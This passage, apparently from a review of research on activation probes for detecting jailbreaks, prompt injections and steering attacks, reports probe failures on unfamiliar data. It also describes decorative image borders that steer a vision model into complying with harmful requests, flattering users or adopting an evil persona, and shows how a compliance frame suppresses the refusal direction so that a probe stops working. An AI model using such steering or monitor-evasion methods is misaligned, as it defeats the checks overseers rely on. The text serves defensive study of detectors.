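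Wang and colleagues then ran four controls to find out what the probes had learned:

- A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84–100% accuracy on the original task, so the task did not require much understanding.
- They replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with harmless content while keeping the structure and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8–37% of these prompts as harmless.
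- They paraphrased these harmless versions, and accuracy rose to 83–100%.
- They tried harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The false-alarm rate was 40–80%.

The bomb-to-bread test is the most convincing of these because it shows directly that the probes reacted to the form of a request. The recovery after paraphrasing is weaker evidence, because probes that label most unfamiliar prompts as harmless would do well on any unfamiliar harmless text, whatever features they had learned.

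In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found a smaller but still serious drop using a wider range of training data. Fomin took 18 datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts and tested a classifier on each one after training it on the other 17. Compared with ordinary testing, the AUC fell by 8.0–16.5 points in four models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.996 to 0.912. The failures were also unpredictable. The classifier caught 98.9% of one set of attacks on AI agents with Llama 3.1 8B, but none with Qwen 3.5 2B.

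Part of the problem may be that the source of a text is easy to read from activations. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy from raw activations and 97% accuracy from sparse autoencoder features. Several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the source. This can't fully explain the problem, because the gap persisted in datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Removing the directions that best identified the source made detection slightly worse on average, and seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

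A diversity detector could have the same problem. If the attacks in a study come from forum posts and the clean texts from scientific abstracts, the difference in dimension that Pedashenko and colleagues found could be enough to separate them.

In later work, *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction to each prompt, asking the model to classify the input, and read the activation at the end of that instruction. On attack datasets not used to train the probe, this raised the average AUC by up to about 4 points. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking whether the input was malicious or benign.

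The controls also show that harmless added text can affect a detector. An irrelevant sentence about the ocean, with its length controlled, barely changed the average AUC in Llama but raised it by 1.3 points in Gemma. An instruction to read the message carefully had almost no average effect in Llama, but only because gains on some datasets cancelled a drop in AUC from 83 to 63 on another.

### Detectors that read a known direction

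Probes do much better when the defender knows which direction an attack uses. Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026), in *SteeringFrames*, trained decorative image borders that push a model's activations in a chosen direction. A border could make a vision model comply with harmful requests, flatter the user or adopt an evil persona, without changing the user's photo or question.

To detect a frame, they projected the last prompt token's activation onto a direction and raised an alarm if the value fell outside its normal range. They set that range with an untrained frame, allowing 5% false alarms. On 96 new prompts for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the results were:

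| What the probe measured | Share of prompts that triggered an alarm |
|---|---|
| A trained frame, along its own direction | 91–100% |
| A trained frame, along a random direction (median of 100) | 6–49% |
| A frame of random noise of equal size | at most 7% |

The noise frame shows that the alarm does not respond to every disturbance of the image. Probes for other personas often went off too, because the persona directions overlap. An alarm is therefore better evidence that steering occurred than of what kind of steering it was.

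Bissenali and colleagues also showed that the directions causally affect the model's replies. They held the projection onto the evil direction at its normal value while the model read the input and wrote its reply, which reduced the share of misaligned replies from 66.6% to 4.9%. Doing the same with another frame's direction left the share at 62.5%. A defender could not use a fall in effective rank to make a similar correction, because effective rank does not identify a direction.

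A measure of diversity might also miss these frames almost entirely. The training procedure rewarded a shift along the chosen direction and penalised changes in all other directions. The closer it came to adding the same shift to every prompt, the less the centred diversity of the last-token activations would change.

However, a directional probe can fail when an attack suppresses the direction it measures. In the unattacked model, the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The compliance frame suppresses that direction, and the AUC fell to 0.55, barely better than guessing.

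The persona probes would probably also flag a legitimate instruction. Bissenali and colleagues computed the persona directions from replies to system prompts that asked for the persona, so the same instruction would presumably set off the alarm when an operator wanted Shakespearean replies. They did not measure false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, where other probes have failed.

### When the direction is unknown

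An undirected measure could still help against a new attack, because a defender can't build a probe for a direction that nobody has identified. But steering is harder to detect without knowing the direction. Suppose activations vary independently and normally along 100 directions, and steering moves an activation by three standard deviations along one of them. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a probe on the right direction detects 91% of steered activations. A test of total distance from the mean detects about 16%, because ordinary variation along the other 99 directions hides most of the shift. With 4,096 directions, it detects about 6%, barely more than the false-alarm rate.

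Real attacks may be easier to catch than this, since random-direction probes detected some of the picture frames fairly often. Fomin tested a training-free detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance by the normal variation in each direction. Its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets was 5.8 points lower than the trained classifier's. The gap was largest for instructions hidden in other text, the kind of attack that worked on Comet.

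Distance describes where a single activation lies, but measuring spread requires a set of activations. An operator could compare the last-token activations from today's prompts with last week's, which might reveal a large campaign but not a rare attack. If one prompt in 1,000 receives a shift of three standard deviations, the variance along the direction of the shift rises from 1 to only 1.009. If half of them receive it, the variance rises to 3.25, which would be easy to see.

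Effective rank would be a poor measure of this change. With 100 directions, it would fall only from 100 to about 98.5, even though one direction has more than three times its normal variance. Examining the variance along each direction would be more useful, because the unusual direction could then serve as a probe for individual prompts.

### How many alarms would be true

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if steering is rare. Suppose it catches 95% of steered inputs, raises false alarms on 5% of normal ones, and one input in 1,000 is steered. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are steered and the detector catches 950 of them. It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 normal inputs. The share of alarms that are true is

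$$\frac{950}{950+49{,}950} \approx 1.9\%$$

For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. Detectors usually catch fewer targets when they are set to raise fewer false alarms. David and Fomin say their results at a 1% false-alarm rate are in the range of those from an earlier study, whose probes caught 43% of their targets. At those rates, about 4% of alarms would be true.

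The false-alarm rate also depends on where the text comes from. At its default threshold, Fomin's classifier for Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 0.4% of one set of ordinary instructions but 17.4% of ordinary office emails, neither of which it had trained on. It caught 66.7% of indirect injections. If one email in 1,000 contained such an injection, only about 0.4% of the alarms in an email assistant would be correct.

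A detector can still be useful as a first filter if a second check takes little compute. If another detector with the same 95% and 5% rates examined every flagged input and made independent errors, 27% of the inputs flagged by both would be steered. Two diversity measures would probably make correlated errors, because an unusually repetitive page could trigger both. A directional probe might be a better second check if someone already knows the direction.
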